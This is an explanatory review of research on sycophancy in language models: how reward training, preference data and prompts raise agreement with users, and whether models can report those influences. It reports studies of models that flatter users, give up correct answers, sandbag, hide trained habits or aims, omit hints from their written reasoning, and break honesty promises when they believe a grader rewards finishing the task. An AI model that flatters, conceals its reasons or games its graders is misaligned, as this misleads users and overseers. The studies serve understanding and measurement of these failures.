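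The starting rate also matters. A model that agrees 1% of the time would reach only 7% under the conditions that raised the other model's agreement rate from 60% to 92%, and a model that never agreed would stay at zero. Wilson and Verplanck had the same difficulty with adverbs.

Scores vary from answer to answer, which complicates the prediction. When the penalty is weak, the highest scores count most, so a few agreeable answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. Training also only approximates the ideal balance between reward and penalty.

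### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 of the answer pairs that paid raters had compared for the AI company Anthropic. They had a language model label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used the labels to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Any one feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by at most about six percentage points, but a shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, more than twice the gap in the example.

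The raters also favoured truthful answers, which can conflict with their preference for agreement. To test which preference was stronger, Sharma and colleagues compared answers that endorsed 266 common misconceptions with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the preference for agreement, because the endorsements were the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no reasons. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsements, though for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

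In more recent work, people's preference for agreement looks weaker and less uniform. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered choices from people in five countries. Much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right.

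The three collections differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions favour agreement more because they share the mistake. Chatbot Arena's voters did this, but the collections differ in too many other ways to test the idea.

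If supporters of a policy prefer answers that support it, and opponents prefer answers that oppose it, a reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with people, whichever side they take. Such training resembles Norman Endler's experiments more than the telephone interviews.

### What models did before anyone rewarded them

In the first large study of sycophancy, in 2022, Ethan Perez and his colleagues gave language models questions from simulated users who first stated their opinions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large base models in that study already tended to agree with the user, and that reward training on human preferences neither increased nor removed this tendency. Another researcher later repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

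Sharma and colleagues found that as Claude 2 went through reward training, it more often praised work that the user claimed to like and repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often and were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested. Sycophancy was present before reward training began.

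Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such results. For each of many questions containing a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. The same reward can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others, so the overall change depends on which questions researchers ask.

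Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at successive stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. In one test they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. Every base model shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Some of this shift was not deference, since merely mentioning an option produced between half and all of the shift that the professor's claim did.

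In the other test, the user objected after the model had answered correctly: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models that could do the task mostly kept their answers. All the later versions gave up correct answers more often than their base models, even when the researchers compared answers given with equal confidence. So deferring to a claim seems to come from learning to predict text, while giving in to an objection seems to come from later training. But that later training includes imitation as well as reward. In one model family, models gave in most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced this tendency. In another, it increased at every stage.

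The base models supply the starting rate, or operant level. Without them, researchers could easily have blamed reward for agreement that was there already.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

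As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose agreement with a false belief scores 0.1 lower than correction on the main signal, but 0.3 higher in users' ratings. With the main signal alone and the same penalty as before, training lowers a model's agreement from 60% to 17%. If users' ratings make up 30% of the reward, the combined gap is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.02 in favour of agreement. Training then raises agreement from 60% to 69%, even though the main signal still has more than twice the weight of the ratings.

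OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. The episode is persuasive evidence that reward training can produce sycophancy in a widely used product. It is weaker evidence that users' ratings in particular caused it, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version that lacked only the ratings.

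### More reward, and then none

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled test, with an AI judge in place of human raters. They picked twenty values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. A language model wrote scoring instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness instructions had the judge reward answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with instructions that either emphasised a value or favoured its opposite.

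After ten training steps, the copies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, by which time it was positive for all twenty values. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen these values in order to find an effect. Twenty values chosen at random produced differences in both directions.

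Skinner's account predicts this steady growth. In contrast, DeNike's participants improved suddenly, and those of Leftwich and colleagues did no better with extra trials. However, the Llama figures are averages over twenty pairs of models, which could hide sudden jumps in individual ones.

Extinction was quick in Verplanck's study, where people voiced fewer opinions within ten minutes once their conversation partners stopped agreeing with them. A language model's weights don't change until someone trains it again, so a finished model doesn't become less agreeable when users stop approving.

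Further training may not remove the habit. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often an open model, OLMo 3, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, across its published training stages. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after preference training, then stayed about the same through a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

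The worked example suggests why this can happen. Suppose a later training stage rewards agreement and correction equally, and penalises departures from the model that already agrees 92% of the time. The model then scores highest by staying at 92%. If the penalty is instead for departures from the original model, it scores highest by returning to 60%.

### Agreement that nobody rewarded

The rise from 12% to 32% is surprising because OLMo 3's preference data contained no obvious examples of giving in to the user. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn of conversation. Blank and colleagues found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none of the preferred answers in those 11 abandoned a correct claim to satisfy the user.

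The researchers traced most of the increase to the half of the data in which a large model had written all the preferred answers and a small one all the rejected answers. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to cave in as the small one. Preference training moves a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and here it seems to have passed on the large model's tendency to cave in along with its better writing. A model trained only on this kind of data caved in 35% of the time, but the rate was 0.6% when the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred.

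In 15 further training runs with other pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of caving accounted for 76% of the variation in the result. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples helped little, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

OLMo 3 became more likely to give in on factual questions after training that had not rewarded giving in. Nothing in the human experiments generalised this far. Even the lasting effect that Insko found concerned the same topic on which the students had heard "good".

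Rewards can also accidentally strengthen a behaviour that is easy to see. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to write messages that users would react to with "Love". The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate training and to 2.8% with the most aggressive training, perhaps because people tend to leave that reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation. In one case, the chatbot answered a user's gibberish by saying goodbye repeatedly.

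### How agreeable are recent models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 commercial and open models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although newer models had replaced most of them by the end of 2026. The test used 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing when it should not, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Developers train all such assistants with some form of reward, so differences this large show that the outcome depends heavily on what they reward and how. On average, models agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2%) than with those who seemed open to it (14.0%).

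Newer models do not seem to be getting steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no upward trend when they sent 102 models from 17 companies descriptions of 30 decisions, each time mentioning which way the user was leaning. Anthropic reported in 2026 that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that excessively discouraging or moralising replies had become slightly more common. Training against agreement risks producing such replies, because a model can avoid flattery by being disagreeable.

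Conlon and Schwardmann also had 1,500 people make some of these decisions, with or without a chatbot's advice. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Another version was instructed to be even more sycophantic. People found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. If users' ratings follow the same pattern, they should stop rewarding extra agreement at some point. But these people wanted help with a decision, and someone who has just quarrelled with a friend may rate the same flattery differently.

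### Approval within one conversation

Reward training changes a model's weights, so it affects every later conversation. Verplanck's students, by contrast, influenced a friend within a single conversation. When a user tells a chatbot "exactly, you're right", the approval can affect the model's next reply only by becoming part of its input, because the weights stay the same.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model agrees with a user, even when the model's weights stay the same. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with 93% of statements on certain topics, whichever side the user took, when the prompt framed the exchange as a chat with a casual friend. The same model agreed with 5% when the wording was neutral and 2% when the prompt called for an expert.

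Information about the user has a smaller effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) also found increases in most of the models they tested, but invented conversations made GPT 5.1 agree less.

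None of these experiments used approval as a reward. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Reward Is Enough*. They gave a model a numerical score after each answer, then showed it all its previous answers with their scores. Its answers improved as the record grew, without any change to its weights. The reward was as explicit as Verplanck's pencil taps, and the model earned it for doing a task well rather than for agreeing.

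A closer match to the human experiments would have a simulated user discuss a series of unrelated questions and praise the model whenever it agreed. A second user would praise it whenever it disagreed, and a third would give the same amount of praise at random. If the model came to agree more on new questions with the first user and less with the second, the praise would have worked as a reward for agreement and not just as a sign of a friendly conversation.

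Even that result could have an explanation like the one Insko and Cialdini gave for people, that approval works by giving the listener information. Praise after agreement may indicate that the user is well informed or wants support. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It treats factual sycophancy as a failure of a useful ability, in which a model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight. An intervention inside the models that reduced sycophancy also made them less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, as one would expect if both depend on the same mechanism.

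Any effect of a user's praise should end with the conversation unless the product carries information into the next one. Many chatbots now do this by storing memories of the user, and OpenAI said that memory had in some cases made sycophancy worse. A user's approval can also have a lasting effect if the user presses the thumbs-up button and the company trains the next version on the ratings.

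## Can a language model report what it was rewarded for?

Greenspoon asked each student four questions after the word-listing was over. A chatbot asked similar questions may well reply that training on human ratings tends to make models agree with users. That reply is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because models learn from a great deal of text about chatbots. Similarly, a student who had read Greenspoon's paper could have explained the plural-noun rule without noticing the murmurs.

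A model could describe its tendency to agree, name the reward that produced that tendency, or say during a particular answer that the user's view has influenced it. It could do any one of these without the others. OLMo 3, for example, gave up correct answers more often after preference training, although almost nothing in its preference data rewarded giving in. If the model said that it tends to give in when users object because giving in was rewarded, it would be right about the tendency but wrong about the cause.

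Greenspoon's rule can be stated in one sentence, but a reward model's rule may take more than one. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement on some questions and correction on others.

### Tendencies that nobody described

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* that models can describe tendencies that their training never mentioned. In one experiment, they trained a model to always take the riskier option in choices such as a guaranteed sum or a 50% chance of a larger one. The training examples never labelled that option as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes one of the questions the model was then asked: "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" The model answered "Risk-seeking". Models trained to take the safer option could also report their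 tendency, so the training had not simply taught every model to call itself risk-seeking.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this experiment and two others by Betley's group with open models. They trained one model to write insecure code and others to play a game in which the model has to get the user to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first. Then they asked each model whether it preferred risk or safety, how secure its code was on a scale from 0 to 100, or which of ten listed words it wanted the user to say. With ordinary fine-tuning, the answers matched the training 100% of the time for risk, 82% for insecure code, and 72% and 68% for two secret words.

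In their most useful control, they applied the internal change from one kind of training to a model and asked it about the other kind of behaviour. The change from insecure-code training led to reports of risk-seeking only 10% or 11% of the time, and the change from risk training led to reports of insecure code 18% to 22% of the time. The training had therefore not just made the models more likely to report faults in general.

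These experiments provide limited evidence about reward because the models learned by imitating examples, and nobody scored their answers. The evidence is also limited because some questions hinted at the answer. One stated that the model had been trained to choose between lotteries in a particular way and asked which way, which left few plausible answers besides taking risks or avoiding them.

### Reports without self-observation

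*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for such reports. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, or vectors. Adding a fixed vector at one point in the network can push whatever the model writes towards some concept. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on risky or safe choices, the training added nearly the same vector whatever the text was, even for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In a model trained to be safe, the vector pointed towards words like "cautious" and "lowering". When the researchers skipped the usual training and fitted a single vector directly, the model still described itself correctly.

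A model that has been pushed towards "risk" will tend to choose the gamble and to answer "risk" when asked to describe itself. It can give that answer without having observed any of its own choices. Verplanck similarly treated the rules people state as another behaviour with its own causes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats the same finding as evidence that the reports depend partly on an introspective mechanism, since they reflect something inside the model. Both readings fit the data. But even if the report is introspective, it describes only the tendency, not how the tendency arose.

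The reports also failed when the tendency was conditional. Betley's group had found that models trained to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared could sometimes report having a trigger, but Wang and colleagues could not reproduce this. Their model took risks almost perfectly in line with the trigger, but was worse than the untrained model at reporting that it had one. A contingency is also a conditional rule, so this failure matters more here than the success with plain risk-seeking.

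Random preferences are a harder test because a model cannot guess them from general knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

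*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeats the experiment with models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and finds signs of accurate reports about the random preferences only at the largest size. One 32-billion-parameter model learned the behaviour well before it could report it. Between an earlier and a later stage of training, its score for making the right choices rose modestly, to 0.92, while the faithfulness of its reports rose steeply, to 0.83. It was not trained to describe itself. The experimenters then disabled the newly trained weights one layer at a time and found that the preferences took effect five or six layers earlier in the network in the later version than in the earlier one. This suggests that a preference must be available early enough in the processing for a report to draw on it.

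This is a clearer answer about timing than DeNike could get from people. For a while the model acted on preferences it could not report accurately. The experimenters could question it at each stage without affecting what it learned next.

### Knowledge of itself or of chatbots in general

*Looking Inward (2024)* argued that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. Models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and their predictions changed when further training changed their behaviour. More recent evidence is less encouraging about what models can report without training in self-prediction.

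*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions about their own behaviour with how they behaved in nine tests, including one of sycophancy. That test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions hardly correlated with their behaviour (0.04 on average across the tests, and 0.03 for sycophancy). They mostly predicted that they would not give in to pushback, and Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% in every subject.

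Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation for sycophancy to 0.37. The correlation was higher, at 0.43, when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models to predict the behavior of capable AI agents in general, and also when they averaged the other models' predictions about themselves. It was highest, at 0.67, when they used how often other models had actually given in. Asking about "you" mostly made the answers more flattering. Where a high rate would be harmful, models working from a description put their own rate 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general.

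After controlling for other models' behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still added some information about its own sycophancy (a partial correlation of 0.21), which is slight evidence that the predictions reflected something specific to that model. However, Blandfort and Pawar had not planned this analysis, and a model could get the same result by being good at judging which questions are hard to defend.

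*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) found a much closer match between models' reports and their behaviour. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful in many other ways. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of their answers.

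The models' self-ratings matched their behaviour less well after the retraining. In the trivia models, measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the behavioural score used only the worst of ten answers to each question. Even so, the retraining seems to have reduced self-rated harmfulness more than actual harmfulness.

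Vaugrante and colleagues looked for a large change between versions of a model, which a general push towards "harmful" could produce in both answers and self-ratings. Blandfort and Pawar instead tested whether each model could identify where it was weak, in chemistry or in law. An ordinary chatbot would need this second ability to report when it will agree too readily, and there is little sign that models have it.

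### Questioning a model about a flawed reward

Nobody seems to have published a direct counterpart to Greenspoon's experiment, which would reward a model for agreeing, keep any description of the reward out of its training text, and then ask the model what it was rewarded for. The most similar existing case is the "reward model sycophant", a model that researchers deliberately trained to exploit the known biases of reward models. They trained it on invented documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, then used preference training to discourage it from disclosing its aim.

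Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, asked an open version of this model 100 general questions about its behaviour. It reported two of its 52 trained habits. The researchers then added an adapter, a small set of extra weights they had trained on hundreds of other models with known habits so that each model would describe its own. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the 52. It never reported that it was trying to score well with reward models, which was the reason for all 52 habits. Similarly, one of Dulany's participants might have said that she listed a lot of jewels but not mentioned the murmur.

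The comparison is limited because the model had learned about the reward by reading, and its trainers had taught it to keep quiet. Its silence is therefore little evidence about a model that has only received rewards.

Another experiment in the paper suggests a more general reason for the omission. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, most of the models reported at least once that they complied with harmful requests, but did not mention the cipher. This may be because the cipher's name appeared only in the users' messages, which the training did not teach the models to produce. In ordinary reward training, the score does not appear in the model's answers either. If this explanation is right, models should be better at reporting what they do than what was rewarded.

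Adapters can also make models report habits they do not have. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tried the same kind of adapter on seven models with a hidden habit, such as adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes, and one model without any. The rate of correct reports ranged from 100% for some habits to zero for others. Where the rate was close to zero, more than 95% of the reports described a habit the model did not have.

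Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method detected all seven habits and produced about half as many false reports. But it trains the model on answers that open with phrases like "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual", and a model that has started this way has to name something. This is a stronger version of the old worry that interview questions suggest their own answers.

False reports also make true ones weaker evidence. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that had learned to underperform on purpose, and 33.0% of their reports mentioned deliberate underperformance or something similar, compared with 15.8% of reports from models with other faults. One such report should therefore only about double the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose (33.0 / 15.8 ≈ 2.1).

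### Does the written reasoning mention the user's view?

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. DeNike similarly had women write down their thoughts as they went along, and both methods raise the question of whether the writing describes what produced the response.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues put biasing cues into prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their reasoning did not mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave models trained to reason at length multiple-choice questions containing six kinds of hint, and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chen's team also found that when reinforcement learning led models to rely more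 on hints, their reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. This result comes closest to showing a reward changing behaviour that the model does not report, though the rewarded behaviour was using hints, not agreeing with anyone.

Young repeated the test with 12 open models, some released in early 2026, and found that they acknowledged the hint more often, in 69.7% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The rate was 77.7% when the hint was the answer an automatic grader expected, but only 53.9% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, the hint meant to test sycophancy. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Chen's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably explains part of the difference.

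The measured rate of disclosure depended heavily on the scoring method. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the answer had depended on the hint. A second procedure first searched for phrases such as "professor said" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. It put disclosure of the professor's opinion at 97.3%. But a model may write that the professor favours B and that it will work the problem out itself, then answer B without ever writing that the opinion affected its answer. Wilson and Verplanck similarly found that participants could notice the reinforcer without knowing what earned it.

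Many products hide or summarise a model's reasoning, so users may see none of it. Using keywords alone, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young's test has two limitations as a measure of awareness. First, it examined only cases in which the hint had changed the answer, so a model that always wrote "the professor has persuaded me" would score 100%, even though it would also write this when the hint had not changed its answer. Second, deferring to a Stanford professor may be sensible, and the professor isn't in the conversation to be pleased by agreement, so the test may be weak evidence of how often a model acknowledges wanting to agree with the person it is talking to.

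Studies of agreement with users suggest that the influence can work through the model's reasoning. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning generally made models less sycophantic, but that models sometimes reached the user's answer through one-sided arguments or calculation errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares such reasoning to a defence attorney arguing for a conclusion already reached.

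But the model may not have settled on its conclusion before it began reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports removing individual sentences from the reasoning of four small models to find which sentences committed the model to the user's wrong answer. In all four, the commitment developed during the reasoning rather than being fixed by the prompt. Feng and colleagues also found that the tendency to agree shifted during reasoning. A person who looks for reasons to agree with a friend and finds some can sincerely give those reasons as the explanation. A model's reasoning could likewise leave out the user's influence even if every sentence in it affected the answer.

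### Reasoning about the grader

Some models write about what a grader will reward. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how this increased while the company trained o3 with rewards for capability, before any safety training. The model speculated, not always correctly, about hidden tests and how its answers would be scored. In a test of whether it would refuse dangerous instructions, a model may work out that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the tester rewards obedience. Mandler and Kaplan's participants made a similar mistake when they took the murmur to mean that they were saying the wrong kind of word.

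How often models reason explicitly about graders depends heavily on the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found such reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts from two o3 checkpoints, on tests designed to bring it out. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

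Unwritten reasoning about grading may be more common. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

None of these figures concerns agreement. Most of the evidence comes from coding and from tests of honesty or rule-following, where a model has good reason to expect an automatic check. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model may rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users, without considering a grader at all. Such a model could agree with users because it had been rewarded for agreeing, yet have no idea of a reward to report.

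Højmark and colleagues also developed a test that does not depend on what the model says. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the two were reversed. If the copies behave differently, beliefs about the grader must be affecting what they do. After explicitly promising to be honest, a late o3 checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

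Like Grings's announcement about the shocks, the documents changed behaviour by changing a belief, in this case about reward. Nobody has yet reported the same test with agreement as the rewarded behaviour.

### What a sound awareness test would include

An experiment on whether a model is aware of being rewarded for agreement should use a rule that the model can't guess from what it has read about chatbots. Researchers could toss a coin for each of ten topics to decide whether to reward the model for agreeing with the user or for correcting them. They would repeat this with several copies of the model, using new coin tosses each time. A copy that was only guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of naming the rewarded behavior correctly for all ten topics. The researchers would also have to check that each copy had learned to behave differently across topics, because otherwise it would have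 no learned difference to report.

The questions should start open and become more specific, because a single open question may miss knowledge the model could use. To meet Shanks and St. John's criteria, the last question should closely resemble the task, such as asking which of two answers would have scored higher. But as with a choice between "shoes" and "shoe", the model may simply pick the answer it is now more likely to give.

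Questioning a person during conditioning might make them aware of what is being rewarded. Researchers can avoid this with a model by saving a copy at every stage of training and asking each copy every question in a separate conversation, so that one question can't suggest the answer to the next.

Leading questions are especially risky here because the trait being studied is agreement. A sycophantic model may answer yes to "You tend to agree with users, don't you?" and no to "You don't just agree with people, do you?" because each answer agrees with the questioner. The researchers should therefore word half the questions each way, as Ostrom and Goldstein did with their statements about pay television, and count only findings that hold under both wordings.

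They should also put the same questions to the original model, to copies trained with other rules, and to unrelated models, and ask about AI assistants in general as well as about "you". Blandfort and Pawar found that most of the apparent self-knowledge in their results failed at least one such comparison. Another group of copies could learn the rule from documents that state it. If those copies often fail to report the rule, the questions are failing to detect knowledge that the copies have, as Richman and colleagues found when they tipped off their students.

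Some reports will be partly right. For example, a model might report that its training rewarded being supportive. Researchers could test this by instructing the original model to be supportive and measuring how much more often it agrees, much as Dulany checked his participants' category rule. If the instruction produces most of the trained model's agreement, the report describes a correlated hypothesis and should count as partial awareness. If the instruction produces little of that agreement, the report describes something other than a correlated hypothesis.

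Researchers also need to know whether training has rewarded the reports themselves. Developers train chatbots to describe themselves as honest and helpful, and a rater may well prefer "I always tell users when they are wrong" to a more accurate answer. In one of OpenAI's test scenarios, the share of o3's reasoning that mentioned grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% after later training, and the misbehaviour also fell. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about grading and oversight or had only stopped writing about them. An experiment could avoid some of this uncertainty by excluding all questions about the model from the reward training.

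Testing whether a model recognises the user's influence on a particular answer requires a different procedure. Researchers would ask the same question many times each with the user's opinion, with the opposite opinion and with no opinion, to measure how much the opinion changes the answers. They would then compare how often the model reports being influenced when the opinion makes a large difference and when it makes none. A model that can recognise the influence should report it much more often in the first case, and should be able to say which way the opinion shifted its answer.
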